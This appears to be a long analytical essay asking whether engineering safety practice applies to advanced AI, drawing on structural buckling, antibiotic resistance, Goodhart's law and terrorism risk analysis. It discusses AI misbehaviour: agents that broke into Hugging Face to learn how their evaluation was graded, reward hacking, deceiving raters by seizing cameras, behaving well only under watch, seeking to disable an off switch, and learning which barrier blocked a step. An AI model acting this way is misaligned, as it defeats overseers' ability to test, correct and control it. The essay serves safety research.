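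Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that more research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, astronomers once gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They also doubt that anyone would give important work to a system that took its orders too literally. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They call even deception "a mere engineering problem", since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

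They do single out reinforcement learning on one objective over a long period as especially prone to misalignment. For example, a program meant to win a boat race learned to circle indefinitely and hit the same targets for points. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

The argument about the robot relies on tests revealing the fault before anything important depends on the robot. That should work for a robot that steals on its first errand. But a system may behave well on small errands only because they give it few options, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when it has more. Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to have pictured serious accidents happening after a system has left the laboratory.

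They revised this part of their view in September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet during an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

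They thought other parts of their view had held up. They had expected dangerous behaviour to become visible gradually, and these agents attracted wide publicity while still bad at hiding what they had done and far from causing serious harm. Known methods of control would have prevented the incident, but controlling more capable agents is "not a solved problem". They would put extra money into control before alignment, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies invest enough. If so, people may be able to keep using these systems, but the protections will need constant work, which is quite different from the claim that a failure, once fixed, stays fixed.

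*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another 2026 essay by the same authors, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a case that doesn't depend on such fixes. For years, attackers and defenders have both had software tools that can find security flaws at a scale no human could match. In the internet's early years, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The defence came from better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws, without restrictions on who could use a computer.

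This evidence comes from a field where defenders face opponents, so it would still be relevant if an AI system turned out to be an opponent. It suggests that people can live with adaptive threats without permanently stopping them, provided that each attack does only limited damage. It is harder to say whether the damage from AI will be limited, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

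An optimist can also point to how institutions learn from accidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that infected some 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. System administrators who mostly didn't know each other improvised a defence overnight. An official emergency response team with four part-time workers followed about five weeks later, but a wider international network took until about 2005. The commentary warns that we won't have nearly two decades to build a similar response for AI.

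Its title comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that even flawless management could not prevent some accidents in complex systems. He called these accidents normal, but he wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning such technologies rather than accept the accidents.

### The case for a specification

Joshua Achiam, who counts himself among those who worry about existential risk, complained about people who reject the safety practices of other fields. In 2021 he thought that adopting other engineers' best practices would be enough to "get there". A year later he said the most important thing anyone could do was to write a specification, "even if it's like pulling teeth".

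AI companies now do some of what Achiam proposed. One reader of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes's answer to Achiam, observes that much of their safety work on chatbots is writing a document that says how a model should respond when someone asks for a bioweapon, asks for medical advice or asks whether it is conscious. The document gets longer as models become more capable. Another reader thinks current models are relatively easy to align this way. These comments are not measurements, but they suggest that Achiam's proposal was at least workable for the products of the time.

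Byrnes thinks it would be a waste of time for AGI, though he does not object to the engineering practices themselves. He calls them the bare minimum for getting something to work the first time in a new situation. His former colleagues relied on a specification, a known environment, a predictive model and detailed tests. People also have to check that the software meets the specification (verification) and that the specification meets the users' needs (validation). A good organisation investigates its near misses as well as its accidents. Byrnes believes that AI companies lack the culture and time for such work, and mostly lack the desire. He sees this as a criticism of OpenAI and its competitors, not of the people Achiam was criticising.

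His former colleagues could specify an instrument in one sentence. It had to measure a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits, within a stated range of conditions. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. On a given day it might be using methods that don't yet exist and judging its success by intuitions that a human would need years to acquire.

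One objection is that the specification only has to cover what the AI must *not* do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that an AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, and that if it follows their spirit, the list might as well have one item, "Don't do bad things." He adds that in either case nobody knows how to establish that the AI will obey. His point about spirit seems a little hasty, because examples can help convey the spirit of a rule. Armstrong's cleaning robot would learn more from several examples of vases it must not break than from an instruction to be good, and judges use earlier cases in much the same way.

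Another objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can proceed by trial and error. Byrnes agrees that trial and error would be enough if developers could run unlimited, low-stakes tests of exactly what they cared about. But he expects that millions of very fast systems will eventually keep learning, coordinate with one another and invent new technologies. No safe test could reproduce the world these systems would be working in, partly because they would have changed it.

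Very little of Byrnes's argument requires the AI to be an opponent. Even an AI that was completely loyal to the owners of the company it ran would make decisions that nobody had specified, in conditions that nobody had tested. His main case is about these missing specifications and distribution shift. His remark about loopholes does involve search, but only run-time search by a system that is trying to get things done. Someone who rejected all of the previous section's arguments about adaptation could still accept his main case, on the ground that engineers know what an aircraft is for and what weather it will fly through, whereas nobody has specified or tested everything such an AI will do.

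Engineers also face the second of these problems, distribution shift, when new materials or much smaller components take a design outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Distribution shift therefore gives Byrnes a contrast with mature engineering, but a much weaker one with engineering that is attempting something new.

### Narrow tasks and Leveson's methods

Several of Byrnes's readers thought he had chosen too ambitious an example. One suggested aiming for high reliability on much smaller tasks, such as making a single run of a language model withstand certain kinds of hacks 99.99% of the time. Vehicle engineering is useful even though it doesn't solve every problem that cars cause. Byrnes answered that reliability in one situation is different from robustness when the situation changes. He was willing to believe that language models could be made reliable, but said nobody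 had yet built one that users couldn't jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules).

Another reader proposed restricting the most powerful systems to jobs that give them few ways to affect the world. An AI could prove theorems that a simple program then checked, or write software inside an isolated computer. Engineers could specify these jobs and describe their environments, which would supply most of what Byrnes says is missing. Byrnes is not satisfied, mainly because he thinks there is an enormous incentive to build AI that can run companies for years without human help. He may be right about the demand, but that doesn't make the engineering comparison unfair for the narrower systems.

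A different rejoinder draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Her accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen when every part works as designed, if nothing keeps the whole system out of a dangerous state. Two methods put this into practice: CAST, for investigating accidents that have happened, and STPA, for finding hazards in advance. In STPA the analyst:

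1. names the losses that nobody is willing to accept and the states of the system that could lead to them;
2. maps the people and devices that control the system, and the feedback they receive;
3. asks how each control action could be unsafe, for example because someone takes it too late or not at all;
4. works out what could cause that to happen, and adds constraints to prevent it.

The reader who recommended these methods gave the example of a device that lightning must not strike. Its designers would treat being outside in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent, and would not have to specify everything else the device does. The same reasoning could apply to a coding agent. If the loss to prevent is the destruction of a customer's records, one dangerous state is the agent having write access to the only copy. The company can prevent that state by keeping a backup the agent can't reach, even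 without knowing why the agent might delete anything.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can specify success. It also avoids Byrnes's dilemma about the letter and spirit of the law, because the surrounding system enforces the constraint whether or not the AI understands it. It helps less with distribution shift, because the analyst still has to identify the dangerous states in advance, and an AI that invents new kinds of business may also create hazards that nobody has thought of.

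One reader therefore suggested controlling the things we do understand, such as electricity and computing hardware. Engineers could build a switch that cuts the power to a datacentre and isn't connected to any network. They could make it very reliable because it would be much simpler than the AI, and they wouldn't need to predict what the AI would do. But the switch's operators would need to recognise when to use it, and act in time.

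A reader who had worked on large cloud computing systems said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement takes far more money than the last and sacrifices far more features and development speed. He suspected that any company that took safety seriously enough to make those sacrifices would lose to its competitors. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that regulation has stopped competition from undermining safety before, in industries including steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation, by making companies bear the costs of poor safety.

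## The view that the difference is one of degree

On this view, hazards range from fixed ones, such as a crack, to opponents, such as a burglar, and the fairness of the engineering comparison depends on where a given AI system lies in that range. People who defend the comparison tend to have something like the crack in mind, while people who reject it tend to think of something like the burglar. Many processes lie between the two. Engineers who trim a bridge to the least possible weight may arrive at its weak point without meaning to, and bacteria become resistant to a drug without knowing that anyone is using it.

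### From cracks to burglars

The steps of the range run roughly in this order:

| Step | Example | What may happen after a countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hazard | A fatigue crack in a panel | The hazard follows the same law as before |
| Optimized design | A column with no spare weight | Nothing, until engineers optimize the design again |
| Natural selection | Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic | Variants that survive the drug multiply |
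| Training search | A model in training under a new penalty | Training strengthens whatever scores best despite the penalty |
| Run-time search | An agent whose command fails | The agent tries another command within seconds |
| Opponent | A burglar who knows the guard's rounds | The opponent changes methods, hides them or attacks the countermeasure |

The order is only approximate. In one respect, natural selection is closer to an opponent than training is, because bacteria keep evolving for as long as people use the drug, whereas a model's parameters stop changing when training ends. A single AI system can also appear in several rows, because training shaped it, it may search while it works, and the computers it runs on can overheat. We therefore have to judge the comparison separately for each kind of failure.

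### Structures trimmed to their weak points

A column under a growing load stays almost straight until the load reaches a critical value, and then the column suddenly bows sideways or its walls wrinkle. Engineers call these shapes buckling modes. Each has its own critical load, and a perfect column fails at the lowest one.

Suppose an engineer has a fixed amount of steel for a square tube with thin walls. Doubling the tube's width multiplies the load at which it bows by four, but it also halves the thickness of the walls, because the same steel has to go round a wider tube. A wall's resistance to wrinkling depends on the square of the ratio of its thickness to its width. Doubling the width cuts that ratio to a quarter, so the tube wrinkles at a sixteenth of the earlier load. A narrow tube therefore gets stronger as the engineer widens it, until it would bow and wrinkle at the same load. Widening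 it further makes it weaker, so in theory that width is the best.

Real tubes are never perfectly straight or flat. In his 1945 doctoral thesis, the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how much small imperfections reduce the strength of a structure that weakens as it buckles. An imperfection of size *ε* reduces the strength by a fraction of roughly *cε*^(1/2) or *cε*^(2/3), where *c* is a constant for the structure and the exponent depends on how the structure behaves just after it buckles. Both exponents are less than one, so even very small imperfections matter. With an exponent of 1/2, for example, making the imperfection a hundred times smaller makes the loss only ten times smaller.

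Koiter later derived a formula for a thin metal cylinder under a load on its ends, with shallow ripples running round it in the most damaging pattern. If *μ* is the depth of the ripples divided by the thickness of the wall, and *λ* is the fraction of the perfect cylinder's strength that remains, then approximately

(1 − *λ*)² = 2.5*μλ*.

Ripples with a depth of 1% of the wall's thickness therefore reduce the strength by about 15%, and ripples with a depth of 10% of the thickness reduce it by about 39%. In a wall one millimetre thick, the deeper ripples would be only a tenth of a millimetre deep.

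Cylinders are this sensitive because many of their buckling modes have nearly the same critical load. *Buckling strength sensitivity for thin-walled tubes with complex imperfections* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the classical explanation for why the strength of thin-walled tubes, such as wind turbine towers, varies so much.

A cylinder's shape makes its strength sensitive to small flaws, but engineers can also produce this sensitivity by optimizing. Michael Thompson of University College London argued this in his 1972 paper *Optimization as a Generator of Structural Instability*. When a tube's wall would wrinkle at the same load that would bow the whole tube, each kind of buckling makes the other worse. Wrinkling makes the wall less stiff, so the tube bows more easily, and bowing compresses one side of the tube more, which wrinkles it further. Small flaws therefore reduce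 strength the most near the design that looks best on paper.

The same thing can happen in a truss, a framework of straight bars. Peek and Triantafyllidis (1992), in *Worst shapes of imperfections for space trusses with many simultaneously buckling members*, note that optimal designs often have many bars that would buckle at the same time, and that such trusses can be sensitive to imperfections.

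The weakness results from the engineer's own optimization, even though the steel does not react to the engineer. The engineer sought the greatest strength in a perfect tube and gave up whatever that calculation did not count, including tolerance for slightly crooked walls. If someone thickens the walls, the repair lasts. But a later engineer who trims the weight again by the same calculation will bring the weakness back, perhaps in another part of the structure. So the third inference from engineering, that a failure once fixed stays fixed, can fail because of how the designers themselves search for better designs.

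The usual remedy is to include imperfections in the calculation. *On stability and the worst imperfection shape in solids* (Triantafyllidis and Peek, 1992) presents a method for finding the imperfection shape that does the most damage to a structure whose modes nearly coincide. Engineers can plan for that shape even though nothing in nature deliberately selects it. They can also include random imperfections in the optimization, which can produce a shell that is stronger and less sensitive to imperfections than one optimized without them. Optimization is therefore not dangerous in itself, provided that the designers know what their calculation leaves out.

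In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle used the name "highly optimized tolerance" for designs that are robust against what their designers planned for but fragile against what they overlooked. One of their examples is a forest whose manager wants as many trees as possible to survive fires. If sparks usually fall in one corner, the best plan is to put most of the firebreaks there and grow dense woodland elsewhere. The forest then loses few trees to the expected sparks, but a spark in the dense part or a gap in a firebreak can burn a huge area. A long record of small fires is therefore a poor guide to how bad the worst one could be.

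### Bacteria on a giant plate

In a forest or a tube, the search ends before the countermeasure meets the hazard. Michael Baym and colleagues filmed a search that continued afterwards (*Science*, 2016). They filled a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide with a jelly on which bacteria can grow, and divided it into bands. The outermost bands contained no antibiotic. The next bands in contained slightly more of the antibiotic trimethoprim than is needed to stop ordinary *E. coli* from growing. The dose rose tenfold with each further step toward the centre, which held 1,000 times the weakest dose.

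The researchers put the bacteria at the two ends. The bacteria spread until they met the first band with antibiotic and stopped at its edge. Then a mutant appeared that could grow in the band, and its descendants spread to the next edge, where the same thing happened. The bacteria reached the centre in about ten days. In a similar experiment with another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, they became resistant to about 100,000 times the initial dose.

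The bacteria knew nothing about the dish or the people who built it. Mutations arose regardless of whether they would help, and the drug removed the bacteria that could not grow in it. Selection did not always keep the most resistant mutants. Some arose behind the advancing front, where less resistant neighbours had already used up the space and food. When the researchers moved trapped mutants ahead of the front, they could grow.

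The bands also helped the bacteria, because each step up in dose gave a slightly more resistant mutant room to multiply. The bacteria had much more trouble going straight from no drug to a very high dose. A countermeasure may therefore work well if it is strong from the start, but fail if people strengthen it a little each time it stops working.

Bacterial resistance is good evidence that a process can get past a countermeasure without any intention, but it is weaker evidence about AI training. A bacterial population produces an enormous number of variants, and any that survive count as successes. Developers, however, choose the score that a model has to achieve, and they can stop training whenever they like or change the score completely instead of gradually raising a penalty.

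### Goodhart's law without and with an adversary

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind this, which help to place the tube and the bacteria. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives short definitions of all four:

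- Regressional Goodhart comes from the difference between a measure and the goal it stands for.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal go together but neither causes the other in the way people assumed, so raising the measure may do nothing for the goal.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with other aims games the measure.

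*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. The team will get some tall players who are not very good, but it can estimate how often this will happen and allow for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system is scaled up, often with little or no warning.

The trimmed tube is a case of extremal Goodhart. The engineer judges strength by the critical load of a perfect tube, which is a fair guide to the strength of real tubes when the two buckling modes are well separated, but a much worse one close to the optimum. A search with no opponent can therefore lead to a sudden, unexpected failure, which gives some support to the view that the difference is one of degree.

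Antibiotic resistance fits this distinction less neatly. Using a drug spreads the strains that defeat it, so a doctor who relies on the drug's past success faces much the same difficulty as someone whose measure an adversary has learned to game, even though no agent is working against the doctor. The search process in AI training can have a similar effect when raters reward answers that impress them but aren't true.

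How much harm this does also depends on the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur.

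Suppose a company scores a million candidate designs, and each score is the design's true quality plus an error. If very large errors are extremely rare, much of the top design's score probably comes from its quality. If they are fairly common, the top design is probably the one with the largest error. The search is equally simple in both cases, so a system's place on the range is not enough to determine how dangerous it is. A simple search on a badly chosen measure could do more harm than a clever one on a good measure.

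### Is a searching system an avoidable mistake?

If AI systems can fall at different points on the range, developers may have some choice about where theirs falls. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed this possibility in 2021, in an essay on his research methodology and in the comments below it. He alternates between thinking of a way to train an AI system and trying to tell a plausible story in which that system ends up strategically deceiving its developers and resisting correction. If he finds such a story, he looks for another way to train the system. This resembles an engineer's calculation of the worst imperfection, because he looks for the failure himself before building anything.

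One of his stories concerns a system that learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the system looks for plans whose videos they would rate highly. But it may understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans would then gain control of the cameras in ways the raters can't see, and produce a video that looks better than any real future could. The search favours these plans simply because they score well. Carrying one out would deceive people, even though nobody gave the system that aim.

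Christiano thought that developers should be able to avoid such outcomes whatever the facts about neural networks turned out to be. A reader replied that such misalignment seemed entirely natural to expect. Christiano answered that if code he had written was now "searching over ingenious ways to kill me", something had gone wrong that felt preventable. He compared it to a program for unzipping files that, when given a malicious file, starts recording everything the user types. Careless programming may well produce this result, but a good programmer should be able to prevent it whatever the facts about compression.

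He did not feel the same about bridges. If asked whether it should be possible to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, he would first ask why it should be. Another participant explained the contrast by saying that every bridge has some load too heavy for it, whereas there is at least some way to handle AI well other than not building it. The load on a bridge comes from outside, but the search in Christiano's example comes from the designer's own code, so the search seems easier to avoid than a physical failure. People usually conclude the opposite from the contrast with engineering.

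Other readers used bridges to ask what counts as a normal outcome. One wrote that most of the bridges someone could design would fall down, but you could still reliably make money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. A critic replied that this depends on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for advanced AI. Eide asked whether bridges hadn't fallen down quite often for thousands of years, before people had seen many designs fail and developed exact models. If so, the bet relies on knowledge that AI developers don't yet have.

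A preventable failure may still be hard to prevent. The reader who had first questioned Christiano pointed out that sitting on a live grenade is preventable too, and so is being killed by a lion that an elite circus trainer could have handled. Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure, and he agreed that failure could be the default result without extensive countermeasures. Most of his optimism came instead from the belief that improvised methods would probably work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. The exchange supports looking for designs that don't search against their makers, but it doesn't show that any such design is available.

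Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic, proposes a similar rule. His non-adversarial principle is that developers should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then rely on stopping it. If an AI system is looking for a way to disable its off switch, a stronger cover for the switch might help, but the developers should mainly want to know why the system is looking. A design that depends on that search failing has already gone wrong. The rule still allows barriers as a precaution in case the developers have misjudged the design.

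Developers may sometimes be able to move a system away from the adversarial end by giving it something it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* observes that some unintended preferences would take very little to satisfy, and that refusing "needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one". It proposes that developers satisfy these preferences as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously, and only if doing so wouldn't make it less useful or substantially risk giving it more ambitious aims. Engineers can't do this with a crack, which has no preferences. But the proposal assumes that developers know what the system wants, which they may be unable to find out if it hides its preferences.

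### What remains when the system is not an opponent

Even if developers follow Yudkowsky's rule successfully, they still need to know how the system will behave when it has an opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and they can safely test it only when it has no such opportunity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith called this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (August 2025). Like Byrnes, he thinks developers would have no second attempt if the system took control.

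Carlsmith does not think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him, although Bob has never had the chance, and he notes that engineers landed people on the moon at the first safety-critical attempt. He then lists five things that make the problem harder with AI. The system may be working against its developers, and the developers may be unable to judge whether its behaviour is good, unable to produce good behaviour even in tests, short of suitable test situations, or unable to understand what is going on inside the system. An engineer with an unfamiliar machine could recognise all of these difficulties except the first.

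His plan for solving the problem has four steps:

1. get the system to follow instructions in situations where tests are safe;
2. make sure it isn't faking this good behaviour;
3. make sure the good behaviour carries over to dangerous situations;
4. give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

The second step deals with opponents, so the third can be what he calls a "science of non-adversarial generalization". He illustrates it with a system that never meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, in training or testing. The system has a button that would give it more computing power and help with almost any task, but its developers don't want it to press the button. They train it not to press the button with other people, but leave fans of a few other teams out of the training and test whether it also refrains with them. If it does, and the system isn't misleading anyone,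 there is no special reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans. A bridge engineer reasons in much the same way after testing spans shorter and longer than the planned one.

But the move to dangerous situations may be unlike any change that developers can study safely. *Giving AIs safe motivations* therefore recommends changing one thing at a time, by increasing a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options and testing it thoroughly before giving it any. We can roughly predict how a very kind person would respond to an opportunity to rob us, but we would be much less sure if we had first given that person a new drug that increased intelligence.

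Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) argues that AI systems with alien motives could still be safe in the situations they actually meet. He admits that his argument doesn't answer every worry about the nearest unblocked strategy, which a system with a long-term goal might still take without deceiving anyone.

It also isn't always clear which step a system belongs to. Some systems might care only about getting a high reward on their current task. Carlsmith would by default leave such a system to the third step, because it isn't trying to spoil its developers' future research. But it might still deceive whoever is grading the current task to get a high reward, and he concedes that the line "can get a bit blurry".

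How a system is trained seems to affect where it falls on the range. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, training purely on prediction has so far produced predictors rather than agents, even at much larger scale, while reinforcement learning in which models hacked their rewards has led to serious misalignment. If this pattern holds, "AI" is too broad a term for the engineering comparison, because two systems with similar networks could fall at different points on the range.

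### A sharp change within the range

The main objection to the view that the difference is one of degree is that gradual growth in an AI system's abilities may have a sudden effect, much as a column under slowly increasing load barely changes until it buckles. At some point, a system can represent the people overseeing it well enough to predict what they will test and how they will respond. If it also has a goal they would stop it from pursuing, it now has a reason to behave well only while they are watching.

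Carlsmith, who is otherwise sympathetic to treating AI safety as a science, gives this objection a lot of weight. Very few sciences study a subject that is trying to mislead the researchers, and he names this as a key difference between AI and technologies such as nuclear reactors. Such a subject also leaves less room for error, because if a system is actively planning to do something catastrophic when it gets the chance, giving it the chance is already a disaster. A model that has accidentally learned to cheat on some tasks, by contrast, may never do anything catastrophic.

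*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, written before most current agents existed, replies to such fears by describing progress toward general AI as fast but smooth. It predicts that new capabilities will bring "ordinary engineering challenges" without making all existing safety methods useless. But behaviour can change suddenly even when performance on tests of ability improves smoothly, as the column shows. A better reply is that AI systems can model their overseers to different degrees. Even a helpful assistant has to model the people it works for, and it becomes an opponent only if it also has an aim that conflicts with theirs and is competent enough to act on it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that dangerous behaviour will become visible gradually, which would give developers some warning.

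Whether the warning helps depends on what developers do with it. If they have a test that detects deception, they can use it to check a trained model, or they can train the model directly until it passes. Carlsmith thinks both could eventually produce a model that hides its deception better, but that training on the test is much more likely to do so, and faster. He would also like developers to study the ingredients of deception separately, so they can learn about it without having to outwit a model that is already deceptive. Developers who instead train a little more against whatever each failed test caught may be repeating Baym's experiment, in which each band of antibiotic prepared the bacteria for the next.

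## What search does to tests, barriers and patches

To support a claim that a design is safe, engineers often add up the ways it could fail, multiply the chances that each protection will fail, and estimate from a run of clean tests how rare failures must be. These calculations depend on assumptions about how the design encounters hazards. A search can violate those assumptions even if it has no representation of the people defending against it.

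### Blocking routes one at a time

Suppose five routes lead to a failure, and taking any one of them causes the failure half the time. A machine that takes one of the five at random each time someone uses it has a failure risk of 0.5. If its engineers make four of the routes harmless, the machine takes the remaining one a fifth of the time, so the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each patch lowers the risk by 0.1, and together the four cut it by 80%, even if the engineers never find the last route.

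A searcher that picks the best open route will take the fifth every time, so the risk stays at 0.5 until somebody blocks that route too. The first four patches still matter, because the last would achieve nothing without them, but they don't visibly improve the failure record.

When the route is chosen at random, the risk is the average over all routes, counting blocked ones as zero, but when it is chosen by search, the risk is that of the worst route still open. Patches can therefore greatly reduce the risk from a searcher if the routes differ enough. If one route caused failure 90% of the time and the other four 10% each, blocking the worst one would cut the risk from 90% to 10%. Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy implies that in rich domains the next route is usually almost as good for the searcher as the one just blocked.

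Some physical hazards also take the easiest route left open. If a town raises most of its levee, the river comes over the part left low. But engineers can find that part by surveying the levee. They can also use protections that don't require a list of routes, such as the steel enclosure Boeing put around the 787's battery.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about the same difference around 2010. Probabilistic risk assessment grew out of studies of nuclear reactor accidents, and the US Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism. A common version multiplies three quantities:

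risk = probability of an attack × probability that the attack succeeds × loss if it succeeds.

The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts this formula for natural hazards, because a storm is no more likely to hit a building whose walls are weak. Terrorists, however, prefer soft targets, so the chance of an attack depends on how vulnerable the target is. The review rated the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes as near the state of the art, but found simple multiplication inadequate for terrorism. It also quotes Norman Rasmussen, who had led a study of reactor safety that assumed failures were basically random. He warned in 1976 that this assumption was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action.

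The contrast with nature is not complete, because people react to a levee even though the river doesn't. According to the review, better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood does get through.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that an estimate of an attack's likelihood can become wrong because the attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He will therefore make only the third-ranked attack, whatever order the experts chose. Another attacker might trust the experts and use whichever attack they think most likely to succeed, so a random ranking would be just as accurate.

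Their next example is more useful for thinking about AI, because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the defenders' analysis. He can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defenders can spend their whole budget on B and reduce its toll to 100,000, or split the budget and reduce the toll of either plan to 200,000. If the attacker has to choose without further information, he chooses B. But suppose he can find out in advance whether B will work, and turns to A if it won't. The expected numbers of deaths in this invented example are then:

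| Defence | Attacker chooses without research | Attacker researches B first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting only B is the better choice in the first case but the worse one in the second, even though the attacker's aims and the initial odds are the same in both. The only difference is that in the second case he can check one option before committing, much as a coding agent can try a command and move on to another if it fails.

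Brown and Cox also suggest that more information for attackers may sometimes reduce the threat. If the attacker could research both plans, he would attack only 72% of the time, because he would stay at home when neither plan would work. They call this the lowest risk in the example. But the drop in attempts is not much comfort, because he would give up only the attacks that would have failed. Without any defences, he would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 60% when he can't research either plan.

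Past failures can also mislead defenders, because they reflect which attacks the attackers chose, and a new defence changes those choices. In another of their hypothetical cases, attacks of type B are easier than attacks of type A for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% and 10%. But elite attackers have mostly used A and ordinary ones B, so overall A has succeeded 46% of the time and B only 11%. Defenders who went by the overall rates would protect against A, and if that drove attackers to B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

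*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) offers a reasonable defence of probabilistic methods. It points out that a probability always expresses someone's belief given what they know. Analysts can start from the present defences and reassess their estimates when the defences change. They may not know whether the terrorists have noticed a new defence, so it helps to show decision-makers the old and new estimates together. Numbers also prevent misunderstandings. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other authors what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

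Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of facts that only the attackers know. They proposed that defenders consider all the probabilities that fit what the defenders do know, and choose the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. They did not reject probability itself, but said its usefulness depended on how people applied it. The two sides seem to agree that an estimate made before a new defence may not hold afterwards. This is also the main lesson for AI developers, but unlike the analysts, they can add a patch, run the training again and measure the result.

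### Two barriers and what a searcher learns

Engineers who don't trust one protection usually add another. Suppose two independent barriers each let through one try in 100. Only one try in 10,000 will get through both (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

How long a searcher takes to get through depends on what it learns from its failures. If it can tell when it has passed the first barrier and can pass it again in the same way, it will need about 200 tries on average, 100 for each barrier. If it learns only whether it has passed both, it will still need about 10,000. A thief opening a safe with two dials is in the first position if each dial clicks at the right number, and in the second if the dials are silent. With five barriers, a searcher that can tell when it has passed each one needs about 500 tries, while one that learns only whether it has passed all five needs about ten billion.

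Feedback therefore matters as well as intent. A determined opponent who learns nothing from partial success may do no better than chance. A training process that doesn't represent the barriers at all can still get through both quickly if its score reflects each one. An error message that identifies which rule stopped a coding agent is useful to the developers, but the agent can also use it to work out which part of its command to change. Even a physical process can keep its partial progress. Rust that has got through the paint continues into the steel, which is one reason people inspect and repaint bridges.

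Defenders can also limit the number of tries. If they shut the system down after 50 failures, a searcher that sees only the joint result has about a 0.5% chance of getting through first, while one that learns about each barrier separately has about a 9% chance. The limit helps in both cases, but any success may be easy to repeat, so a rate of one in 10,000 for the first success is a poor guide to how often later tries will succeed.

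These figures help explain Carlsmith's warning about training a model on a test for deception. If developers include the test in the training score, the search gets separate feedback on that barrier every round. If they use the test only to accept or reject a finished model, the search gets far less information about how to pass. It still gets some if they repeatedly reject models and adjust the training each time.

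### Whether alignment techniques fail together

The two-barrier calculation also relied on the barriers failing independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) asked whether this holds for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to keep AI systems from causing harm. They were responding to a common strategy called defence in depth, which uses several protections so that one can work when another fails.

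In their illustration, ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat every technique, that chance is 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing. A single technique with a 1% chance of failing would then be safer than the ten combined.

Real protections probably fall between these extremes, but even a small shared weakness can account for most of the overall risk. Suppose a common condition defeats all ten techniques in one case in 100, and they otherwise fail independently. The overall risk is then about 1%, and adding ten more techniques with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

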